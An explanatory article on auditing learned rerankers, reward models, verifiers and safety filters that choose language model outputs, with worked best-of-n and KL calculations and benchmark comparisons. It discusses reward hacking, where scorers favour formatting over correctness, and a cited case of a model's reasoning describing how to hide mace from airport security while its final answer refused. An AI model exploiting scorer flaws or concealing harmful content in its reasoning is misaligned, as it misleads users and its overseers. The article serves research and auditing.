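# Auditing learned rerankers and filters that select language model outputs

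## What are rerankers and filters, and where do they sit in a language model system?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation of it. Developers build chat assistants, coding tools and translation services around such models. In many of these systems, a second learned component reads the model's text and gives it a score or a verdict, which determines what the user sees. A reranker picks one text out of several, and a filter lets a text through or stops it. Here, "scorer" means either of these components, and "base model" means the language model that writes the texts.

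The base model works in tokens, units of about a word or a piece of a word. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole text y with tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on is a product:

p(y | x) = p(w1 | x) × p(w2 | w1, x) × p(w3 | w1, w2, x) × …

To write an answer, the system draws a first token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, draws the next, and continues until the text ends. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call this sampling in their survey, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. A second run on the same prompt may draw a different token early on and produce a very different answer. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Each completed text is called a candidate. A base model can therefore produce many answers to a question, some likely and some rare, and a system without a scorer gives the user one of them by chance.

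### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types a question into a chat service that has every kind of check. Few services need all of them, and their order varies.

A scorer may read the prompt before the base model writes anything. In a design from *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a small guard model writes a short assessment of the query, and a fixed text-matching rule extracts from it a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and a list of risk categories. If the prompt passes, the base model writes n candidates. The reranker scores each one and the system keeps the highest-scoring candidate, a procedure called best-of-n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) give five lines of pseudocode for it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Best-of-n does not change the base model, as Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.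 Related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists a learned scorer as one way to choose among answers, along with a majority vote and a second language model that checks the work. The company tried a learned scoring model in tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left this kind of selection out of the released version.

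The winning candidate then goes through the output filter. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a small classifier takes the prompt and response together and returns a probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probability is above a cutoff, the system discards the response and shows a canned refusal. The replacement for a blocked response is called the fallback, and it can be a fixed message or an answer from a different model. At the largest scale, filters determined which questions Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered.

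Filters can also check a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning can contain material that the answer leaves out. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about getting mace past airport security. The model's reasoning described ways to hide the can, but its final response was a refusal. The paper's benchmark therefore tests guard models on the prompt, the reasoning and the response separately.

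Rerankers and filters usually don't affect how the base model generates text. A guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 works on the complete response and, according to *ReasoningGuard* (2025), does not influence the generation process. Other methods steer the base model token by token, for instance by adding a reward to the score of each likely next token before the system samples one.

### What the scorers learn from

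A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or automatic substitutes such as another language model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected; *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, treats this as the canonical set-up. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and response. Its training rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Give each response a positive strength, and let the probability that it wins a comparison be its share of the two strengths combined. Write each strength as e raised to the power r, and the formula becomes

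P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected output's score.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference, as Lambert notes. Each training comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so training also doesn't fix what a score of 1.5 means from one prompt to the next. This is harmless for a reranker, which compares candidates for a single prompt, but it matters a good deal for a filter that applies one cutoff to scores from different prompts.

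A verifier estimates whether a candidate is correct. It is trained on single solutions labeled right or wrong, so it needs no pairs. Lambert describes two kinds. Outcome reward models estimate at each token how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, while process reward models grade each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Despite their names, both count as verifiers because they estimate correctness. The system must then combine these estimates into one score per candidate. Taking the minimum gives an otherwise sound solution a low score if a single step is doubtful, whereas that step may barely change the mean. The field uses the term "verifier" more loosely. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) applies it to unit tests, majority votes, language models acting as judges, and reward models.

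Guard models are language models that developers train to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 41% of them prompts and the rest responses. Because models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, the team used pretrained models without that training to generate the unsafe responses. It then labelled the unlabelled examples by combining votes from several Qwen models. On a validation set with human labels, the models' safety labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The harm categories follow the company's written policy and include violence, self-harm, copyright and "politically sensitive topics". Such a guard model therefore learns to detect largely what earlier language models labelled as harmful under one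 developer's rules.

A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that takes as input the base model's internal activations rather than the text itself. The model already computes these numbers while processing a prompt, so the only extra computation is the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer, with each prompt labeled by whether it was a request for help with a cyberattack. They also tried a cascade, in which a low probe score lets the prompt pass, a high one triggers a countermeasure, and only the prompts in between go to a full language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the error rate below that of the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Google DeepMind has since put probes of this kind into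 user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Highest score or threshold

A reranker that takes the highest-scoring candidate always returns an output, even when every candidate is bad. A filter that applies a threshold may reject every candidate, so it needs a fallback. Iyengar analyses the two rules separately. Under the first, the system submits the top-scoring candidate. Under the second, it submits a random candidate from those the verifier accepts and abstains if there are none.

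An example in Lambert's textbook, about choosing training data, shows that selecting within each prompt and selecting across all prompts can give different results. Five prompts have four completions each. Picking the best completion for each prompt gives five completions with rewards between 0.6 and 0.9. Picking the five highest rewards overall, which here amounts to a cutoff of 0.7, gives two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best completion scored 0.6. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether that completion was really worse or the reward model gives lower scores on prompts of that kind.

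The choice of threshold is partly a policy decision. The Qwen Team's guard model has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation data, a public set of prompts, the largest version reached an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, it reached 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The weights were identical throughout, but the two data sets separate safe from unsafe prompts at different points. The names of settings can also mislead, so an auditor should ask for the numerical threshold. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* defines a "mild" mode that replaces responses whose harm probability is 0.5 or more and a "strict" mode that starts at 0.8, so the strict mode, as defined, blocks less.

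### Five candidates, two scorers

The question "How many days will February 2100 have?" has a definite answer. It is 28, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Suppose the base model writes five candidate answers, and two scorers give them the following made-up scores.

| Candidate | Reward model's score | Verifier's probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| A. "28." | 0.4 | 0.90 |
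| B. "28. Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| C. "29, since 4 divides 2100." | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| D. A friendly, neatly formatted page on leap years that concludes with 29 | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| E. "28 or 29, depending on the calendar." | −0.5 | 0.40 |

The user reads D and gets a wrong answer with the reward model as reranker, but reads B with the verifier. The base model and the five texts are the same in both cases. Without a scorer, a random pick from the five would give a plain "28" two times in five.

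The reward model scores D only 0.4 above B. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the model predicts that about four in ten raters would pick B over D. Best-of-n still shows D every time. Khalaf and colleagues study a softened version that draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where λ sets how strongly the score r affects the choice. With λ = 1, the system would show D about 48% of the time and B about 32%. If the verifier is used as a filter instead, a threshold of 0.85 passes A and B, 0.95 passes only B, and 0.97 passes none, so the user gets the fallback.

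*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives a real example, with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, with bold type and a cheerful opening, and refers to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. The preference formula converts that gap to a preference of only 50.4% for the false answer, but a best-of-n system choosing between these two texts would show it every time. The researchers then found neurons in the reward model whose activity tracked surface features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed them at their median values. This changed under 2% of the neurons and put the correct answer ahead, −3.0625 to −3.1250.

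### Two errors with confusing names

A scorer that accepts or rejects candidates can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one, and "false positive" can mean either. For Iyengar, a verifier's false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. For Wu and colleagues, a guard model's false positive is safe content that it flags as unsafe, which would normally lead the system to block it. Both usages are correct, because "positive" refers to whatever the classifier is meant to detect, which is correctness for a verifier and harm for a guard model. A false positive rate of 5% therefore means either that the verifier accepts one in twenty wrong answers or that the guard model flags one in twenty safe outputs. The Qwen Team, however, calls its safe training examples "positive".

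Names that describe what happens to the text avoid the problem. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on verifiers, reports rates of "false acceptance" and "false rejection". A false acceptance occurs when a scorer lets through a bad candidate (incorrect or dangerous), and a false block occurs when it stops a good or harmless one. The false acceptance rate is a share of the bad candidates the scorer receives, and the false block rate is a share of the good ones, so a false acceptance rate of 5% means that 5% of the bad candidates pass. The fraction of passing candidates that are bad also depends on how often the base model writes bad ones.

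### What an audit has to establish

Someone who sees only the displayed answer in the February example cannot tell whether 29 is the base model's usual answer or a rare slip that the reranker ranked first. The two cases need different remedies, since retraining the base model will do little about a reward model that gives higher scores to friendly formatting. An audit must therefore measure how much the scorer changes the output, which requires either the rejected candidates and their scores or a second run of the same system without the scorer.

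An audit must also find out what the scorer rewards. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which is the number the system computes, from the true reward, which is the quality people wanted. The autumn-leaves pair shows how bold type and length can raise the first without raising the second. Average accuracy is not enough either, because errors affect particular people. A false block affects someone with a harmless question, perhaps a security engineer whose request resembles an attacker's. When a filter wrongly lets dangerous instructions through, the person harmed may never have used the system.

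## How far can choosing among candidates move the output?

If no two candidates ever tie, the size of the shift under best-of-n depends only on n. Each text the base model could write for a prompt has a quantile u, the probability that a fresh sample scores lower. A text at u = 0.9 outscores nine samples in ten. Without ties, a random sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

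Now let the system draw n candidates independently and keep the top one. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n candidates fall at or below u, which happens with probability u^n. The slope of that curve is the density of the winner's quantile:

density at u = n·u^(n−1)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats best-of-n sampling as a reweighting of the base model that multiplies each text's probability density by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the base model's texts that score lower. With n = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for the highest-scoring texts and 1/2,048 for a text of median score. It equals 1 at about u = 0.83, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of texts more likely and all the others less likely.

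The win rate is the probability that the winner outscores one fresh sample from the base model, which equals the winner's average quantile. That average is the integral of u × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, or n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same figure without calculus. If we draw n + 1 samples and give n to the best-of-n system and one to the base model, each sample is equally likely to score highest, so the system wins n times out of n + 1.

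The KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. For each text the system shows, take the natural logarithm of how much likelier the system is than the base model to produce it, then average over the texts shown. Here that logarithm is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-16 has a win rate of 94% and a KL of about 1.84 nats, so the system is typically about six times as likely as the base model to produce the text it shows (e^1.84 ≈ 6.3). Best-of-256 has a win rate of 99.6% and a KL of about 4.55 nats. The KL grows by only roughly 0.7 nats each time n doubles.

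Win rate here is measured by the scorer's own ranking. People may rank the texts differently, and selecting strongly on a flawed score can lower true quality. By the scorer's ranking, best-of-n is very efficient. Gui and colleagues worked out the best win rate that any reweighting by score can reach at a given KL, and best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at n = 2. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that, among methods that only sample and score, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate but not for average reward. The two goals differ when a rare answer is far better than the rest, because win rate counts every win equally, whatever the margin.

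### Short answers and ties

Beirami and colleagues proved that for text the KL formula is only an upper bound, because a base model can write the same answer twice. Many papers have treated it as exact. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which is almost always at n = 16. The true KL is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and can never exceed that, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps rising with n. The win rate levels off at 75%, since half of the comparisons are ties and a tie counts as half a win.

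The formula is nearly right when the base model is unlikely to produce the winning text more than once among n candidates. This is usually true for long essays, which is why Gui and colleagues assume no ties. When a question has a short, predictable answer, the model is likely to repeat the winning text, and the formula overestimates the KL. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a value well above the true KL at about 20 candidates.

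An auditor with access to the base model's probabilities can estimate a tighter bound than the formula gives when the answers are predictable. For each displayed text, the auditor takes the probability ε that the base model gives it and computes ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε], then averages the results over many texts. The expected value of this average is also an upper bound on the KL. A text with ε = 0.2 contributes 1.58 nats at n = 16. For very rare texts this estimate is too high by about one nat, and the paper gives a refined estimator that corrects this.

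### Filters that draw again

Suppose a filter lets through a fraction a of the base model's texts, and the system keeps drawing until one passes. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. A text that fails the threshold now has probability zero, and every text that passes becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The logarithm of the multiplier is the same for every text shown, so

KL = ln(1/a).

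If a filter passes only the top a = 5% of candidates, the KL divergence of its output from the unfiltered distribution is ln(1/a) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The system needs 1/a = 20 draws on average to find a candidate that passes. That candidate's quantile is uniformly distributed over the top 5%, so it beats a random unfiltered candidate with probability 1 − a/2, or 97.5%.

Best-of-n needs about 54 candidates to reach the same 3.0 nats, with a win rate of 98.2%. With only 20 candidates, its win rate is 95.2% and its KL is about 2.0. So best-of-n gets a higher win rate for a given shift in the distribution, while the filter gets a higher win rate for a given amount of computation, which agrees with the general comparison by Beirami and colleagues. But the number of samples the filter needs is less predictable. If only one in a thousand samples passes for a hard prompt, the filter will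 need a thousand draws on average.

When most safety filters block a text, they show a fallback message instead of sampling again. The texts that pass still have the reweighted distribution above, but the user sees the fallback in a fraction 1 − a of cases. The base model would almost never write that exact message, so the KL of the complete output can be huge even if the filter rarely blocks anything. The block rate, 1 − a, is therefore more informative than the KL for these systems.

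### Why a few nats can be enough

A shift of three or four nats is small compared with how much long texts can vary. A page-long answer might have a probability of e^(−300) under the base model, and best-of-100 changes the exponent by less than 4 on average. But controlling a single trait of the answer, such as whether it recommends a certain product, takes very few nats.

Suppose the product appears in 1% of the base model's samples, and the scorer always ranks texts that mention it above texts that don't. Best-of-n then shows a mention unless all n candidates lack one, so the share of outputs with the trait is

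1 − 0.99^n.

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers contain a particular recommendation, and a reranker selects one of those answers whenever it appears among n independently sampled candidates. Users would then see the recommendation 15% of the time at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 92% at n = 256. At n = 100, the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base model's is at most 3.6 nats.

If a share q of samples have a trait, a filter that passes only those samples shifts the output distribution by ln(1/q) nats. That is 4.6 nats for a trait found in 1% of samples and 0.7 for one found in half. A shift of 3.6 nats is enough to fix five independent features that each appear in about half of the base model's samples, since fixing all five takes ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. Those features could include tone, length, political slant, and the presence of a caveat or a closing question.

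Removing a trait can require an even smaller KL. A filter that redraws the 1% of texts containing some topic removes the topic completely, with a KL of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Best-of-n can also suppress traits that the base model shows most of the time. If 90% of its answers to medical questions advise seeing a doctor, and the scorer always ranks those answers lowest, the selected answer contains the advice only when every candidate does. At n = 100, that happens about three times in 100,000.

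An auditor therefore can't treat a low KL as evidence that selection has little influence. Gui and colleagues similarly found large differences in response length among fine-tuned models that the estimated KL did not reflect. In their dialogue tests with n = 8, best-of-n raised the win rate but changed the average length little. Because a scorer can barely affect one trait while largely determining another, auditors need to measure each trait separately.

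### A dial between chance and the top score

Real systems can also favor high-scoring candidates without always choosing the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced soft best-of-n, the softened version described earlier, in which a candidate's chance is proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, so the output has the base model's distribution. As λ grows, the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the February example, the wrong but friendly answer D has a 20% chance at λ = 0, 88% at λ = 5 and 98% at λ = 10.

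Auditors can easily misread λ because its definition varies between papers. The original paper treats λ as a temperature and divides the score by it, whereas Khalaf and colleagues multiply the score by it, as above. With scores between 0 and 1, a λ of 0.1 favors high-scoring candidates fairly strongly under the first convention but makes the choice nearly random under the second.

If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches a tilted distribution, in which each text's probability is its base-model probability times e^(λr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A common kind of fine-tuning, which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, has the same theoretical target, so selection can imitate it without changing the model's weights.

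A scorer may favor a trait without requiring it. If the trait adds a fixed bonus b to the score and is independent of the rest of the score, its odds under the tilted distribution rise by a factor of e^(λb). A trait found in 1% of samples would appear in 7% of outputs when λb = 2, and in 60% when λb = 5.

How quickly the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution depends on λ. For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues bound the KL gap between the two by sinh²(λ/2)/n, where λ again multiplies the score. At λ = 1, 16 candidates bring the bound under 0.02 nats. At λ = 10, bringing it down to 0.1 nats takes about 55,000. The bound is therefore of little use when λ is large, which is when soft best-of-n resembles ordinary best-of-n.

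λ also limits the total shift. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that soft best-of-n with finitely many candidates never has a larger KL from the base model than the tilted distribution does. For scores between 0 and R, that KL is at most λR. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 2, the shift stays under 2 nats even with a million candidates. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method with a single setting, which runs ordinary best-of-n but draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, plus one. For evenly spread scores, its KL exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

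### What selection cannot reach

A scorer can only choose among texts that the base model samples. The chance that a given text is among n candidates is at most n times its probability in a single sample, so selection can raise that probability by at most a factor of n. The same limit applies to any trait, with any scorer. For example, a trait found in 1% of samples can appear in at most 16% of outputs at n = 16. If the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, even a perfect verifier choosing among 100 candidates will return a correct proof for at most one in 10,000 requests on average.

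In another example from Beirami and colleagues, four of five possible outputs are common, and the fifth, which scores highest, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As n grows, the KL divergence first levels off, because best-of-n already selects the best of the four common outputs nearly every time. It rises again only when n nears 10,000 and the rare output starts appearing among the candidates.

The cap applies to each act of selection, so a system that selects repeatedly while writing can move the output much further. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and the base model writes a good version of each one time in ten, independently. An answer with ten good sentences then appears once in ten billion samples, on average. A system that draws ten versions of each sentence and keeps the best before moving on gets a good version of each sentence 65% of the time, while generating only as much text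 as ten full answers. Verdun and colleagues analyze a simplified model of this kind, though they stress that real language does not consist of independent pieces whose scores add up. Beirami and colleagues estimate that, in practice, repeated selection achieves similar results with roughly a tenth as many candidates. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the system selects as well as how many candidates it draws.

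### Selection in laboratory results and products

In February 2025 Anthropic reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Using compute equivalent to 256 samples, a learned scoring model and up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, the system answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, and 96.5% of those in physics. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which uses self-reported figures for other companies' models, lists Claude's score as 78.2% for a single attempt with the same reasoning budget. The gain is 6.6 percentage points, or about 30% fewer wrong answers.

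That is modest compared with a theoretical win rate of 99.6%, partly because the win rate compares whole texts by the scorer's ranking, while GPQA checks only the final choice. On questions where nearly every sample reaches the same answer, selection can change almost nothing. On the others, the scoring model must recognize the right answer. Anthropic also plotted how often at least one sample was correct. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) warns against reading that curve as a real test score, since a system can't use a correct answer it doesn't select.

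Part of the gain may come just from having many samples. xAI's Grok 3 Beta went from 80.2% to 84.6% on the same questions with a majority vote over 64 samples and no learned scorer. In Anthropic's comparison, results with the scoring model kept improving with more samples after the majority vote had levelled off, which is better evidence that the scorer contributed to the gain.

A few months later, Anthropic's *Claude 4* described a similar method for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The system made several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The table shows these results beside the voting results for Grok in Google's model card.

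| Model | Test | One attempt | With selection | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPQA | 78.2% | 84.8% | Learned scoring model |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 79.4% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% | Visible tests, then scoring model |
| Grok 3 Beta | GPQA | 80.2% | 84.6% | Majority vote of 64 |
| Grok 3 Beta | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.3% | 93.3% | Majority vote of 64 |

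Selection raised Claude 4's scores by about seven points, while the larger and smaller models differed by less than one point. The figures don't separate the effect of the tests from that of the learned scoring model, and Anthropic did not state the number of attempts. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the version that produced the higher scores.

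Some reported benchmark scores include the effect of selection. For SWE-bench, Google draws several attempts and uses the same model to rescore them. The model card gives 63.2% for the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no figure for a single unselected attempt alongside it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes the "pro" version in ChatGPT as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses parallel computing when answering a request, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. These descriptions could fit a setting that ends in a vote, a merged draft or a choice by a learned scorer. Information about earlier products is only secondhand. Interconnects relayed reports that o1 Pro searched over parallel answers, and statements by OpenAI employees that o3 used a learned verifier, at least for code.

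OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. If Pro uses a scorer to choose among answers, its rate of bad outputs could differ from GPT-5.5's even though the underlying model is the same. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards. If a system generated 16 answers at that rate and chose one, the rate among chosen answers could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.9%, depending on how the scorer ranked them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's system selects for harassment, but only a test of the complete system can show where in that range it falls.

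## Why does drawing more candidates stop helping, or start to hurt?

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but the user benefits only if the scorer picks it. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the displayed answers often levels off well below that of the best candidate. Sometimes it peaks and then falls, so the system would do better with fewer candidates. When a filter selects the answers, the level of the plateau depends on the filter's average error rates. A decline under best-of-n comes from the scorer's errors on the candidates it scores very highest.

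### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. Iyengar compared it with accuracy after selection on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, using samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, stayed near 43%. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, extra samples only make that answer more certain to win.

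Even coverage grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time, so ten attempts would give a coverage of 96% if every problem were equally hard. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less when both models fail on the same problems, as they tend to do. Mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly five expected if the models had failed independently.

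### The precision ceiling

Suppose a verifier acts as a filter. It accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, its false acceptance rate. From n candidates, the system submits a random accepted one, and having none counts as a failure. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, and define

a = τp, the share of candidates that are correct and accepted,

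s = a + f(1 − p), the share that are accepted at all.

If the candidates for a question are independent, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

S(n) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and drawing more candidates doesn't change it. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of success therefore approaches a/s but can never exceed it, and this limit is called the precision ceiling.

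A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, 27% of its answers are both correct and accepted (a = 0.27) and 34% are accepted overall (s = 0.34), so the ceiling is a/s, or about 0.79. On a harder question with p = 0.05, a = 0.045 and s = 0.14, so the ceiling is only 0.32.

| Candidates (n) | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 |
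|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% | 17% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 79% | 64% | 31% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 79% | 99% | 32% |

The verifier has the same error rates on both questions. The ceiling is lower for the harder question because its wrong candidates outnumber its correct ones 19 to 1, so the verifier accepts about twice as many wrong candidates as correct ones. Accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling only from 32% to 34%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

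False acceptances matter less when n is small. They lower the success rate by at most n × f compared with a verifier that makes none, so with ten candidates and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. With few candidates, false blocks can be the bigger problem. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged whether each proposed repair was correct. With one attempt per problem, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and the system had no second attempt.

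Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described a limit on what drawing more candidates can achieve. They studied models that write programs until one passes the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They then ran the passing programs through HumanEval+, which has much more thorough tests. More attempts can't lower the share of passing programs that contain bugs. For some weaker models, this share was so high that even with unlimited attempts they would do worse than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

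They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each buggy program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computation used, and for weak models it could be zero. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes after fifty failures is more likely to contain a hidden bug than one that passes on the first attempt.

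Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's accepted programs can still be wrong less often, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. At those false acceptance rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. An operator who upgrades the base model still has to remeasure the verifier's error rates, since the old ones may be far too low.

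### When extra judges don't help

An operator might try to raise the ceiling by asking several language models to judge each candidate and following the majority. This works if the judges make different mistakes. Write T1 and F1 for the rates at which one judge accepts correct and wrong candidates, and Tk and Fk for the same rates with a majority of k judges. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so Iyengar's condition for extra judges to lower it is

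Fk/F1 > Tk/T1.

In his example, 40% of candidates are correct. The judges all agree about these and accept 90% of them, so T stays at 90% however many judges vote. Among the wrong candidates, 60% are persuasive. Each judge accepts a persuasive one with probability 0.75 and any other with probability 0.05, so one judge accepts 47% of the wrong candidates. A very large panel accepts 60%, because the majority almost certainly accepts every persuasive one and rejects the others. The ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

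But accepting more wrong candidates doesn't by itself lower the ceiling. If each judge instead accepts any correct candidate with probability 0.6, a large panel accepts nearly all the correct ones. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel accepts just as many wrong candidates as before.

Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The relative increase is larger for the wrong answers, so the condition for harm is met, but only just. The nine calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra computation was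 wasted. On GPQA, extra judges were clearly useful. The majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. A small set of labelled answers, with verdicts from several judges on each, is enough to find out whether extra judges help.

### Why the highest scores matter most

Best-of-n has no threshold, so its success depends on how good the top-scoring candidates are. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected quality of the displayed answer is

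V(n) = the integral of Q(u) × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1.

At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that V can fall as n grows only if Q decreases over some range of scores, meaning that some higher-scoring candidates are worse than lower-scoring ones.

Suppose a scorer ranks candidates well, except that the 0.1% of candidates it scores highest are fluent nonsense. Best-of-n selects nonsense 1% of the time at n = 10, about 10% at n = 100, and 63% at n = 1,000. The usual accuracy test, which checks how the scorer ranks pairs of answers, would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one random pair in 500 includes a nonsense answer.

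Whether Q starts to fall depends on the scorer's errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues treat the score as true quality, which has fixed limits, plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality, and V never falls. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails, V levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, as in Student's t distribution, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and V eventually returns to the quality of a random candidate.

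These results assume that the scorer's errors have the same spread for good and bad answers. If bad answers have the largest errors, they produce most of the extreme scores, and best-of-n can do worse than a random choice even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where quality fell for this reason, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Evidence of decline

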